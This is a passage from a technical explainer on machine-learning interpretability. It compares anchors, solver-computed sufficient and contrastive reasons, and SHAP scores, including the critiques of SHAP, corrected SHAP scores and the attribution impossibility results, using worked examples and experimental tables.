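A pit viper has a tail, a backbone and venom, but no feathers, fins, milk or legs. The model classifies it as a reptile, with a score of 0.0290, because every other class has a negative score. The anchor software explained this prediction with the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins". A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian because it has no tail and no venom. Its score is 0.0079 for "amphibian" and −0.0445 for "reptile".

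We can work out the exact reasons from the table. Adding feathers, six legs, fins or milk, or removing the backbone, would each raise another class's score above 0.0290, so each of these five features is a contrastive explanation by itself. Removing the tail doesn't change the prediction, because it raises "amphibian" to only 0.0079. Removing the venom doesn't either, because "reptile" falls to −0.0445 but still has the highest score. Removing both changes the prediction to "amphibian", so {tail, venomous} is the sixth contrastive explanation. An exact sufficient reason must include at least one feature from each of the six, so it needs the first five features plus either the tail or the venom. Ignatiev and colleagues' repaired rule uses the tail: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

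The anchor has two conditions too many and four too few. Hair and teeth are irrelevant because the model never reads them.

The anchor fails for birds as well as for the toad. A chicken also has no hair, milk, teeth or fins, and the model calls any animal with feathers and no milk a bird. Overwriting other rows with the rule's values, as the anchor software does, would not hide the problem, because a bird's row would still have feathers. Birds are common in the dataset, so it is hard to see how this rule could have reached 95% precision. The search may have run out of options and returned the best rule it had found. The case illustrates well how to find and repair a faulty rule, but it is poor evidence about anchors that meet their precision threshold.

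*Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out that an exact reason guarantees the predicted class but not the model's confidence in it. In the viper example, the model still classifies a non-venomous animal that meets the six conditions as a reptile, but the lead over the next class shrinks from 0.083 to 0.009.

### Dropping features one at a time

The standard way to find an exact sufficient reason is the deletion algorithm:

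1. Start with all the instance's feature values.
2. Pick a feature and ask a solver whether the remaining values still force the output.
3. If they do, drop the feature for good. If they don't, put it back.
4. Repeat until every feature has had its turn.

A solver is a program that either finds values satisfying a set of formulas or proves that there are none. For step 2, the formulas describe the model, fix the remaining values and require a different output. Any solution is a counterexample, so the feature has to stay. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the remaining values guarantee the output.

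For the pit viper, we can skip the ten features that the model never uses. The solver finds a counterexample for each of the five features that the reason must include. If the algorithm tests venom next, it drops that feature because the model still predicts reptile without it. It then has to keep the tail, because without either feature the model could predict amphibian. Testing the tail first would drop the tail and keep venom instead. The order of the features decides which reason the user sees, as it can with tied anchors.

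One pass is enough because adding conditions to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. A feature that was necessary while many others were still fixed is therefore still necessary at the end. This does not hold for rules that allow exceptions, since adding a condition can make such a rule insufficient.

Ignatiev and colleagues also use the algorithm to repair anchors. They test the features outside the anchor first, to try to keep as many of the anchor's conditions as possible. In the viper's case, the repair kept "no milk" and "no fins". The method does not guarantee the smallest possible repair.

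### How hard the search is

The deletion algorithm needs one solver check per feature, but each check can be slow. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) compares three kinds of model, and Arenas and colleagues note the easy case of a minimal reason for a decision tree:

| Model | Check a given set | Find a minimal reason | Find a smallest reason |
|---|---|---|---|
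| Weighted sum with a cut-off | fast | fast | fast |
| Decision tree | fast | fast | NP-hard |
| Neural network with several layers | co-NP-complete | one hard check per feature | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

For boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many decision trees, finding even a minimal reason is NP-hard. Finding a smallest one is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, and most researchers believe the class Σ₂ᵖ is harder than NP. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) defines Σ₂ᵖ as the problems that NP methods could solve given instant answers to co-NP questions. The extra difficulty comes from having to search for a small set and, for each candidate, rule out every counterexample.

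According to *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021), a fast method can list all the contrastive explanations for a decision tree, but no fast method can list all the sufficient reasons. The list of contrastive explanations also shows which features are relevant.

Sufficient reasons are easy to find for a weighted sum because each feature's worst value is obvious. One calculates how far the score could fall if each feature took its worst value, then frees the features with the smallest possible drops for as long as the score stays above the cut-off. *Logic-based Explanations for Linear Support Vector Classifiers with Reject Option* (Rocha Filho, Rocha and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with the score 0.05 − 0.8a + 2b, where a and b lie between 0 and 1 and the prediction is positive above zero. The instance has a = 0.0526 and b = 0.3, so its score is about 0.61. The worst value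 of b would lower the score by 0.6, leaving the prediction positive. The worst value of a would lower it by about 0.76, making the prediction negative. The exact sufficient reason is therefore a alone, although b has the larger weight.

On linear models like this one, exact reasons can be much quicker to compute than anchors. For a dataset of sonar readings with 60 features, Rocha Filho and colleagues needed 0.86 seconds per explanation, compared with 246 seconds for anchors. The comparison favours their method because it uses the model's weights, while the anchor search treats the model as a black box. Neither method's rules were readable, since both kinds listed more than 50 of the 60 features on average. On a wine dataset with 13 features, exact reasons were shorter than anchors for one class (7.4 conditions against 13.0) and longer for the other (7.0 against 2.8).

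### How far solvers reach

Current solvers handle boosted trees of realistic size. In November 2026, *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* reported results for 3,755 predictions from 21 tabular datasets with up to 60 features. The models had 50 trees per class. Finding an exact sufficient reason took an average of 1.5 seconds on a laptop, and no search reached the five-minute limit. The reasons had nine features on average, while the contrastive explanations had about two.

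The same experiments also succeeded on neural networks, but only on tiny ones with two hidden layers of 16 and 8 units. The exact reasons included, on average, almost 20 of the 27 features in the datasets. Contrastive explanations stayed short, again with about two features. They may be more useful to someone who wants to know what to change, although advice that is guaranteed to work must also list about 20 values that have to stay the same.

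For larger networks, researchers usually require a sufficient reason to hold only for inputs within a small distance of the instance, not for every possible input as in the definition above. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) and *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) both do this, so the free features may change only slightly.

Boumazouza and colleagues tested FAME on four networks that classify handwritten digits or traffic signs. The best earlier method took 14 to 185 seconds per image, and its reasons contained 160 to 338 features on average. FAME, which replaces most of the exact checks with quick bounds on the network's output, took 5 to 9 seconds, and its reasons contained 122 to 333 features on average. Because the bounds are conservative, a reason may include features it doesn't need. Boumazouza and colleagues describe FAME's reasons as consistently smaller, but for one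 traffic-sign network the average was 333 features, compared with 313 for the earlier method. They also produced reasons for a ResNet, a deeper type of network for which exact methods alone are currently too slow.

### How many anchors have a counterexample

A solver can also test an anchor, either proving that the rule never fails or returning an input on which it does. Ignatiev and colleagues trained boosted trees on five datasets and ran this check on the anchors for every distinct row. They then repaired the faulty rules and, where possible, shortened the correct ones.

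| Dataset | Features | Anchors with a counterexample | Conditions per anchor | Conditions per minimal reason | Conditions per smallest reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12 | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Lending | 9 | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Re-arrest | 15 | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Compas | 11 | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| German credit | 21 | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 | 6.3 |

The lending model is the exception because its exact reasons are so short. When one or two values fully determine the prediction, an anchor is likely to find them. On the German credit data, an exact reason needs about four times as many conditions as an anchor, so almost every anchor omits some. Finding the smallest reasons for that data took 63 seconds on average, while repairing an anchor into a minimal reason took about 8 seconds.

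LIME did about as badly as anchors. When Ignatiev and colleagues treated its explanations as rules, between 24% and 94% had a counterexample, and they conclude that neither method is clearly better. But LIME requires the user to set the number of features, and they set it to the size of an exact reason. On the German credit data, LIME therefore used about nine features, while anchors used about two. Longer rules have fewer exceptions, so the comparison favors LIME.

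Anchors are not designed to hold for every possible input. A rule with a threshold of 95% may fail on one altered input in twenty, but this test would count it as wrong even if it failed on one in a billion. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes anchors as heuristic approximations of sufficient reasons, and on that view every counterexample is an error. The percentages in the table show how often anchors have at least one counterexample, not how often they would mislead a user.

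Some counterexamples also describe people who can't exist. The income data include both marital status and family relationship, and a solver that treats the two as independent may use a husband who has never married as a counterexample to an anchor.

### Ruling out impossible inputs

Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, tried to remove such cases. (They are not the team behind MAnchors.) Their program first searches the training data for rules that hold without exception, such as "if relationship is husband, then status is married". The solver then considers only inputs that obey all the rules:

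for every possible input z that obeys the rules: if zᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S, then f(z) = f(x)

Sufficient reasons can be shorter when they have to hold for fewer inputs. In one example, a small model predicts a low income for a separated man who is not living in a family. The reason that holds for every possible input lists his marital status, relationship and sex. In the six rows of sample data, every man outside a family is separated. If only inputs that follow this rule are considered, his relationship and sex are enough.

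Contrastive explanations tend to get longer. Changing the man's status to "married" is enough to change the prediction without the rule, but with the rule his relationship has to change as well, because a married man outside a family would break it. For boosted trees on the full income data, the smallest sufficient reasons shrank from 5.0 features to 2.8 on average, while the smallest contrastive explanations grew from 1.1 to 2.1.

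Yu and colleagues then checked explanations from anchors and SHAP, with and without the rules. They used 62 versions of 24 datasets, which differed in how they divided numerical features into ranges. The table gives the average share of explanations that were sufficient:

| Model | Anchors, all inputs | Anchors, rules applied | SHAP, all inputs | SHAP, rules applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision list | 24.03% | 73.85% | 49.47% | 91.72% |
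| Boosted trees | 13.85% | 73.0% | 72.89% | 93.75% |
| Binarized neural network | 6.57% | 70.1% | 58.89% | 95.0% |

SHAP's lead over anchors in this table is weak evidence that SHAP is the better method. A SHAP explanation is a list of scores, so it has to be turned into a set of features before it can be tested for sufficiency. Yu and colleagues took every feature whose score supported the prediction. For the approved loan applicant, all three scores are positive, so this set would be the applicant's entire record, which is sufficient by definition. An anchor search tries to keep its rule general, and each condition it leaves out raises the risk that the rule fails for some input. Yu and colleagues found that most of the correct explanations from either method contained unnecessary features.

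Speed depended heavily on the type of model. These are average times per explanation, in seconds:

| Model | Exact reason | Exact reason, rules applied | Anchors | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision list | 0.002 | 0.001 | 3.8 | 42.6 |
| Boosted trees | 0.080 | 0.082 | 0.351 | 0.006 |
| Binarized neural network | 0.196 | 0.152 | 11.4 | 183 |

SHAP was fastest on boosted trees, probably because of TreeSHAP. The exact method was fastest on the other two model types. Its times exclude the search for rules, which happens once per dataset and took less than 30 seconds for 59 of the 62 datasets. The models were small, with 25 trees per class or a few narrow layers, so the ranking may not hold for larger ones.

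### What the rules leave out

The rules create a problem similar to the one with conditional SHAP scores. Take the population in which income and credit history always match, and the second loan model, which doesn't use history. If the solver is given the rule that the two match, "clean history" becomes an exact sufficient reason for approval. Yu and colleagues give a stranger case, a model that outputs 1 when at least two of three features are 1. The input is (1, 1, 0), and the rule is that whenever the third feature is 0, the other two are 1. The third feature being 0 is then a sufficient reason for the output of 1, even though a 0 counts against that output. Such reasons help predict the model's output on realistic inputs, but they don't show which features the model uses.

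The rules may also exclude real people. On average, each rule held for about 99% of held-out rows, but the program found almost 2,000 rules per dataset, and an input has to obey all of them. Together, the rules could exclude many people even if each one excludes only a few.

Létoffé and colleagues describe a simpler restriction, checking sufficiency only on a sample of inputs, such as the training data. This is fast and works for any black box, but it makes sufficiency easy to achieve by accident. If nobody else in the sample has an applicant's exact income, that income alone counts as a sufficient reason.

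### What the two studies establish

The 2019 results show that a short anchor rarely guarantees the prediction, except for models as simple as the lending one. The 2022 results show that many of the failures depend on unusual inputs. For boosted trees, about 86% of anchors had a counterexample among all possible inputs, but only 27% had one that obeyed the rules. Applying the rules cannot add counterexamples, so roughly two thirds of the failing anchors failed only on combinations that never occurred in the training data.

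The remaining 27% is an unreliable estimate of the share of anchors with realistic exceptions, because the rules may exclude real people, which would make it too low, or miss some impossible combinations, which would make it too high. Neither study measures how common the exceptions are, so neither tests whether anchors reach the promised 95% precision. Better evidence on precision comes from the held-out rows that Ribeiro and colleagues used and from the counts by Narodytska and colleagues. Average precision was mostly as high as promised on the held-out rows, but much lower in the counts, which gave every combination equal weight.

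Someone with access to the model can use the solver to check whether an anchor holds for every possible input. In the 2019 experiments, this check took less than 0.2 seconds on four of the datasets and 1.3 seconds on the German credit data. When an anchor fails the check, the solver returns a specific counterexample, and a loan officer can judge whether such an applicant could exist.

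## Why a SHAP score and a sufficient reason can disagree

SHAP can give a score of zero to a feature that fixes the model's output on its own, and a positive score to a feature that makes no difference once the first one is known. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, show this with a model of two features, x₁ and x₂, each equally likely to be 0 or 1:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
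|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The instance is the last row. The output is 1 whenever x₁ is 1, so "x₁ = 1" is an exact sufficient reason. It is the only one, so x₂ is irrelevant.

### How the contributions cancel

The average output over all four rows is 0.75. It is 1 over the rows with x₁ = 1, and 1.25 over the rows with x₂ = 1. The contributions in the two possible orders of arrival are:

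| Order | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| x₂, then x₁ | 1 − 1.25 = −0.25 | 1.25 − 0.75 = 0.5 |
| Average | 0 | 0.25 |

Learning that x₁ = 1 rules out both unusual outputs, −0.5 and 1.5. If nothing else is known, this raises the expected output. If x₂ = 1 is already known, learning x₁ = 1 rules out only the high output of 1.5, so the expected output falls by the same amount and the two contributions of x₁ cancel. The score of x₂ comes from the order in which x₂ is learned first, because x₂ = 1 then rules out the output of −0.5.

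In *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) turn the example into a family of models by replacing −0.5 with 1 − 6α and 1.5 with 1 + 2α. The score of x₁ is then always 0, and the score of x₂ is α, which can be arbitrarily large. The model above has α = 0.25.

x₂ can rank above x₁ even when the score of x₁ is not exactly zero. Suppose we replace the output 1.5 with 1 + c and the output −0.5 with 1 − d, where c and d are positive. The scores are then (d − 3c)/8 for x₁ and (c + d)/8 for x₂. The score of x₁ is zero only in the special case d = 3c, but x₂ has the larger score in absolute value whenever d > c.

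### Two kinds of answer

A sufficient reason for the output of 1 depends only on whether the output stays at 1, so −0.5 and 1.5 count the same. SHAP scores also depend on the direction of the change, so a possible output above 1 can offset one below it. The disagreement disappears if SHAP is applied to a yes/no output that equals 1 when the model's output is 1 and 0 otherwise. The scores are then 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

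But the methods can also disagree about a yes/no output. The refused loan applicant has a low income, a clean credit history and a long time at the address. The only exact sufficient reason for the refusal is "low income", so credit history is irrelevant. If 1 stands for approval and 0 for refusal, the SHAP scores are −0.375 for income, 0.125 for history and 0 for time at the address. History has a positive score because it counted in the applicant's favour. The sufficient reason leaves it out because a clean history doesn't help guarantee a refusal.

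SHAP divides a quantity among all the features. A sufficient reason selects some of them and offers a guarantee:

| | SHAP scores | Sufficient reasons and anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | How much did each feature move the output away from the base value? | Which of the instance's values are enough to keep the output the same? |
| Form of the answer | A signed number for every feature | A set of features, without signs or ranking |
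| Reference point | An average output, or the output for a baseline | All possible inputs, or a required precision on altered inputs |
| Scope | This instance | Every input that meets the rule |
| Redundant features | Share the credit | One can be enough, and the others are left out |

The applicant has a low income and a poor history, either of which is enough for a refusal. SHAP gives each a score of −0.125, but a single sufficient reason includes only one of them.

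### The case against SHAP

Huang and Marques-Silva regard these disagreements as a defect in SHAP, not a difference in purpose. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, argue as follows:

1. An irrelevant feature, which occurs in no exact sufficient reason, is never needed to keep the prediction or to change it.
2. A measure of importance should give irrelevant features a score of zero and relevant features some other score. At the very least, it should not rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one.
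3. SHAP scores can break these rules even when there is no estimation error.
4. People use the scores to decide which features to examine, so the scores can direct their attention to the wrong ones.

For any number of features from four upwards, there are yes/no models in which an irrelevant feature has the largest SHAP score. In the four-feature example, the output is 1 if x₄ is 1 and exactly one of x₁, x₂ and x₃ is 0. For the instance (1, 1, 1, 1), the output is 0. Keeping x₁, x₂ and x₃ at 1 guarantees this output whatever x₄ is, so x₄ is irrelevant. Its SHAP score is 0.17, while the other three features score −0.12 each.

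A relevant feature can also score zero. Another of their models outputs x₁ if x₃ is 0, and x₂ if x₃ is 1. For example, a lender might judge new customers by their credit report (x₁) and existing customers by their account history (x₂). For an existing customer with a good record on both, "existing customer" and "good account history" together form an exact sufficient reason for approval. Being an existing customer is therefore relevant, but its SHAP score is 0 because it raises the expected output when only the account history is known to be good, and lowers it by the same amount when only the credit report is known to be good.

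The mathematics is sound, so the argument depends on whether a feature's importance should reflect its relevance. Anchors would often fail the same test of relevance. The anchor for the pit viper listed hair and teeth, which the model never uses. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) classes anchors as an informal method, whose rules may not hold.

### How often irrelevant features outrank relevant ones

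The proofs show that such models exist for any number of features, but they guarantee very few of them. For four features, the proven minimum number of yes/no functions in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one is a single function. The real number is far higher. In an earlier search, the same two researchers had checked all 65,536 yes/no functions of four yes/no features, giving every input equal weight:

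| Problem | Functions with at least one case |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.7% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% |
| A relevant feature has a score of zero | 11.9% |
| A relevant feature scores zero and an irrelevant one does not | 4.0% |

These percentages make the problem look more common than it is for individual predictions, because a function counts if even one of its 16 inputs is affected. The search found 105,184 misrankings among about 1.05 million pairs of function and input, so they affect at most about 10% of predictions. Most of these functions are also very unlike trained models.

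*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* adds evidence from models published by others or built by the researchers from public data. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 19.7% of the 768 possible inputs to a decision tree for diagnosing meningitis, and for 16.8% of the 486 possible inputs to a textbook tree that judges whether fruit is ripe. In five decision diagrams, which test one feature at a time as trees do, this happened for 11.5% to 33.3% of the instances tested. Misrankings therefore also occur outside contrived functions, although all of these models are small and the scores assume that every combination of feature values is equally likely.

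### Smooth models

One objection to some of the early counterexamples is that they had several classes and computed SHAP scores by averaging the class numbers. An average of class 1 and class 7 is meaningless if the numbers are only labels, and analysts normally apply SHAP to a class's probability or raw score instead. Létoffé and colleagues accept that such examples can seem artificial, but show that the problem also occurs in models with a continuous numerical output.

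One of their models has two features that are uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. With α = 0.25, its output is:

| | x₂ at most 1 | x₂ above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ at most 1 | x₁ | x₁ − 7(1 − x₁)(x₂ − 1) |
| x₁ above 1 | 2x₁ − 1 | x₁ + (x₁ − 1)(2 − x₂) |

All four formulas give 1 when x₁ is 1, so for the instance (1, 1) the value of x₁ alone is again sufficient. The averages are the same as in the opening example (0.75 with nothing known, 1 with x₁ and 1.25 with x₂), and so are the scores, 0 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂. Near this instance, a small change in x₁ alters the output, but a change in x₂ alone does not.

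The model is Lipschitz continuous, meaning its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Researchers often try to give neural networks this property so that tiny changes to an input can't cause large changes in the output. Létoffé and colleagues also sketch how to round off the model's corners without altering the averages, which makes it differentiable as many times as one likes, so smooth models can have the problem too. These examples are hand-built, however, and do not show how often the problem arises in trained regression models.

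### Whether SHAP answers a different question

The obvious defence of SHAP is that it is meant to measure how far each feature moves the expected output while other features are still unknown, not whether the feature is relevant. Many of the supposed errors make sense under this definition, because the irrelevant feature's value moves the expected output away from the prediction.

For example, the meningitis tree gives a positive diagnosis to a patient over five years old who has no petechiae, which are small spots of bleeding under the skin. Age and the zone where the patient lives form one exact sufficient reason, and age and the absence of vomiting form the other. The absence of petechiae is irrelevant, yet its SHAP score is −0.143, larger in size than the 0.045 that zone and vomiting each receive. For some other patients, the presence of petechiae is an exact sufficient reason for the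 same diagnosis. Their absence is therefore evidence against it, so a doctor should expect a negative score. A doctor who ranked the features by the size of their scores, ignoring whether each was positive or negative, could easily misread the explanation.

Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate this defence for their four-feature model, in which x₄ has a positive score and the output is 0. They argue that the score can't be read as x₄ helping to change the output to 1, because an irrelevant feature is never needed for that. They are right that x₄ isn't needed, but a positive score doesn't imply that it is. The score is positive because the output can never be 1 when x₄ is 0, so learning that x₄ is 1 makes an output of 1 more likely until the other features' values rule it out.

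In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva reply more broadly that when the decisive feature gets a score of zero and a useless one gets the largest score, the scores will mislead people however they are interpreted. Štrumbelj and Kononenko, early advocates of the method, had written that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" receives a contribution of zero. Huang and Marques-Silva consider this refuted under any ordinary meaning of "influence".

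That is a fair criticism of the wording, but not of the theorem. The dummy axiom gives zero only to a feature that never changes v, and in the opening example x₂ raises v from 0.75 to 1.25 when it is added first. Huang and Marques-Silva also argue that one counterexample is enough to refute a theory. Theirs would refute the claim that SHAP scores track relevance, but the axioms don't include that claim.

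Relevance also has drawbacks as a standard of importance, because it doesn't depend on how likely the other inputs are. Suppose the lender also approves anyone who has been a customer for 50 years, which is true of one applicant in 10,000. The refusal of the applicant with a low income and a clean history now has one exact sufficient reason, "low income and not a 50-year customer". Under the critics' rule, not being a 50-year customer must outrank the clean history, which is still irrelevant. Yet not being a 50-year customer has almost no effect on anyone's chance of a loan, while a clean history has a large effect.

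The defence is weaker for x₁'s score of zero. Someone who saw only the scores 0 and 0.25 would probably conclude, wrongly, that x₁ played no part in the output. A table of interactions would correct this by showing main effects of 0.25 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, with −0.25 for each feature's half of the interaction. A SHAP score of zero can therefore mean that a feature does nothing or that its effects cancel, and a user can't tell which from the score alone.

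Reactions to the critique have been mixed. Huang and Marques-Silva disclose that the NeurIPS conference, which had published the original SHAP paper, rejected their refutation in 2023. *Communications of the ACM* accepted an extensively revised version of *Explainability is NOT a Game*. Some researchers responded to the criticism by looking for replacements. Biradar and colleagues, for example, score features with power indices, which political scientists use to measure each voter's influence. Others have defended SHAP by pointing to its record. In their 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues quote one such defence, based on discoveries made with SHAP and the 2017 paper's more than 34,000 citations. They reply that popularity cannot establish rigour, and they want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions in the many publications that relied on SHAP. The citations do prove little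 about the method, but a conclusion needs reassessment on these grounds only if it treated the scores as evidence of which features were necessary or sufficient.

### Corrected SHAP scores

The critics do not reject the Shapley formula itself. They blame the value function, and Létoffé and colleagues propose replacing the average output with a test of sufficiency:

v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction, and 0 otherwise

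A feature now contributes 1 if its arrival makes the set sufficient, and 0 otherwise. Its corrected score is the share of arrival orders in which this happens, so no score is negative and the scores add up to 1. People have used the same calculation to measure voting power since 1954, when Shapley and Martin Shubik counted how often a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

In the opening example, adding x₁ always makes the set sufficient, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. In general, a corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The numbers assigned to classes no longer affect the score, because it depends only on whether the prediction stays the same. For numerical outputs, the user has to decide how small a change must be to count as "the same".

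These advantages come with a drawback, as the decisions on three loan applicants show. Time at the address scores zero for all three under both methods.

| Applicant | SHAP, income | SHAP, history | Corrected, income | Corrected, history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, clean history (approved) | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Low income, poor history (refused) | −0.125 | −0.125 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
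| Low income, clean history (refused) | −0.375 | 0.125 | 1 | 0 |

The corrected scores no longer show that a clean history counted in the last applicant's favour. They are also identical for the other two applicants, although the approval depends on both values while either value is enough for the refusal. Létoffé and colleagues proved that the scores are the same whether the game is built from sufficient reasons or contrastive explanations. Income alone and history alone are the approved applicant's contrastive explanations and also the refused applicant's sufficient reasons, so the two applicants get the same scores. A user who wants to know whether one value or both must change to reverse the decision therefore needs the reasons themselves.

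A milder correction sets v(S) to the precision of the rule that fixes the features in S. This is easy to do in existing software by having SHAP explain a yes/no output, whether the prediction stays the same. On six small decision trees with more than two classes, Létoffé and colleagues found 43 instances in which the standard software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one, and none when it used the yes/no output. But this correction can't fix the problem for models that already have a yes/no output, such as the four-feature example, where it changes only the signs of the scores.

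### Computing the corrected scores

Testing sufficiency can be much harder than averaging. Exact SHAP scores can be computed quickly for deterministic and decomposable circuits when features are independent, but Létoffé and colleagues proved that computing the corrected scores for the same circuits is NP-hard. A fast method exists for a model written out as a full table of inputs and outputs, but the table doubles in length with each added yes/no feature. As of the 2026 overview, nobody had found a polynomial-time algorithm for more compact models.

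*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) therefore estimates the scores with a program called nuSHAP. The program adds features one at a time in random orders, as permutation sampling does, and in each order credits the feature that makes the set sufficient. To avoid calling a solver at every step, it tests sufficiency only on a sample of inputs. Each test takes time proportional to the number of rows times the number of features.

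An irrelevant feature still scores zero when feature orders are sampled, because adding it never makes a set sufficient, whatever the order. However, this holds only for relevance within the sample of inputs. If that sample contains no exception to a rule, nuSHAP treats the rule as certain, even if the model's predictions violate it on other inputs.

In a sample, any value that no other row shares also counts as sufficient by itself. If an applicant's income, age and balance are each unique in the sample, the first of them added in any ordering gets all the credit, so each scores 1/3. Conditional SHAP scores have the same weakness, and the remedy is similar: Marques-Silva and colleagues let users count nearby values as matching.

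They compared nuSHAP with the SHAP library on 11 datasets, using the rows that the SHAP library had itself generated. The measure of agreement, rank-biased overlap, runs from 0 to 1, and their settings covered the top five features with most of the weight on the top three. The table gives results for six of the datasets, as the 2026 overview reports them, with SHAP scores ranked by size regardless of sign:

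| Dataset | Features | Average overlap | SHAP time | nuSHAP time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 0.84 | under 0.1 s | 1.5 s |
| Mux6 | 6 | 0.69 | under 0.1 s | 1.5 s |
| Adult (census incomes) | 14 | 0.31 | 3.4 s | 1.9 s |
| Spambase | 57 | 0.42 | 0.5 s | 2.7 s |
| Coil2000 | 85 | 0.08 | 28.2 s | 1.7 s |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 0.00 | 281.3 s | 48.9 s |

Marques-Silva and colleagues conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the two rankings. That fits the digit data well, but on the iris data the rankings mostly agree. Low overlap doesn't establish which ranking is better, because the two methods measure different things. Part of the disagreement on images may come from ties, since many of the 784 pixels probably have corrected scores at or near zero, which makes their order arbitrary. The running times show that sample-based corrected scores are practical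 on datasets of this size.

### What the scores cannot reveal about changes

Users often want to know how the output would respond if a feature changed slightly, which neither relevance nor an average contribution tells them. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove a general limit on using attributions for this purpose. The limit applies to methods that are complete and linear (also called locally accurate and additive), so it covers SHAP.

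Even when a model has only one feature, its SHAP score doesn't determine how the prediction will change if the feature changes. Suppose incomes are spread evenly between 0 and $100,000, and a lender gives one point for every $1,000 of income. An applicant with $60,000 gets 60 points and the average is 50, so by completeness alone the SHAP score for income is 60 − 50 = 10. Now suppose a second lender uses the same rule except between $55,000 and $65,000, where it gives 120 points minus one for every $1,000. The applicant still gets 60 points and the average is still 50, so the SHAP score is still 10. But an extra $1,000 of income would raise the applicant's total to 61 points with the first lender and lower it to 59 with the second.

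Even an expert could not use the SHAP score to tell these lenders apart. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same thing can happen with many features if the class of possible models is rich enough to allow such local changes, as the class of neural networks is. A test based on the attributions can then do no better than random guessing at determining, for example, whether raising a feature would raise the output or whether the model is sensitive to the feature at all.

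The theorem depends on its assumption about the class of models. If the user knows that the model is linear, dividing the SHAP score by the feature's distance from its mean gives the coefficient, which answers the question completely. The theorem also shows only what can happen, so it does not imply that SHAP scores are uninformative about every trained network, but it does mean that a user can't rely on them for advice about changes without knowing more about the model.

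Testing the model directly avoids the problem. For either lender, two model calls, at $60,000 and $61,000, answer the question. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first stating the task precisely, because repeated model calls aimed at that task can then outperform a complicated attribution method.

The theorem doesn't cover anchors, because a rule has no scores to add up. It doesn't cover corrected SHAP scores either, because they add up to 1 regardless of the prediction and the average. Anchors also come from testing the model directly, but those tests change only the features outside the rule. If both lenders approve applicants with at least 50 points, "income between $50,000 and $75,000" is an anchor for this applicant's approval with either lender, but it doesn't show that a small raise would help with one and hurt with the other.

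## Explaining text, images and language models

Unlike a loan application, a sentence or a photograph does not come as a list of features, so someone has to choose the units before explaining a prediction. These may be words, sentences, image regions or tokens (the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model processes). They also have to choose what replaces a withheld unit.

### Units and stand-ins

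An explanation method can withhold a word by deleting it or by replacing it with a similar word, a word suggested by a language model, or a mask token that marks the gap. It can withhold an image region by replacing it with a blank patch or part of another image.

Suppose a sentiment model gives the two-word review "not bad" a score of 1. It also gives 1 to "very good", −1 to "bad", "very bad" and "not good", and 0 to "not" alone or to an empty text. It labels a text positive if the score is 0 or more. The explanation of "not bad" then depends on the units and the stand-in:

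| Units | Stand-in | SHAP scores | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | nothing (deletion) | "not" 1, "bad" 0 | "not" |
| Words | a mask token that lowers the score by 0.2 | "not" 1.2, "bad" 0.2 | "not" and "bad" |
| Words | half of the time, "very" for "not" and "good" for "bad" | "not" 0.5, "bad" 0.5 | "not" and "bad" |
| The whole phrase | nothing (deletion) | "not bad" 1 | no conditions |

When the altered copies of "not bad" are made by deleting words, adding "bad" lowers the model's score by 1 if "not" is absent and raises it by 1 if "not" is present. The SHAP score for "bad" is the average of these changes, which is zero. The anchor is "not", because the only altered copies that contain it are "not" and "not bad", and the model labels both positive. A user relying on this rule would wrongly expect the model to label "not good" positive. Replacing words with similar ones instead of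 deleting them avoids this mistake, because the altered copies then include "not good".

A single substitute can matter a lot in a trained model too. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) uses a version of the language model BERT that labels the review "plot is fun but confusing" negative. If "brief" replaces "confusing", the probability of a negative label is only 0.03, but it rises to 0.51 if "practice" also replaces "plot". In this comparison, "plot" appears to count against the negative label, although Lu's reference ranking puts it second among the words that support that label. SHAP scores often misplaced "plot" and "but", whether the substitutes were random or fitted the context. Lu proposes giving more weight to substitutes that carry no information about the label. The reference ranking is debatable, however, because Lu selected it from rankings that language researchers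 had suggested.

### "Not bad", a beagle and "What"

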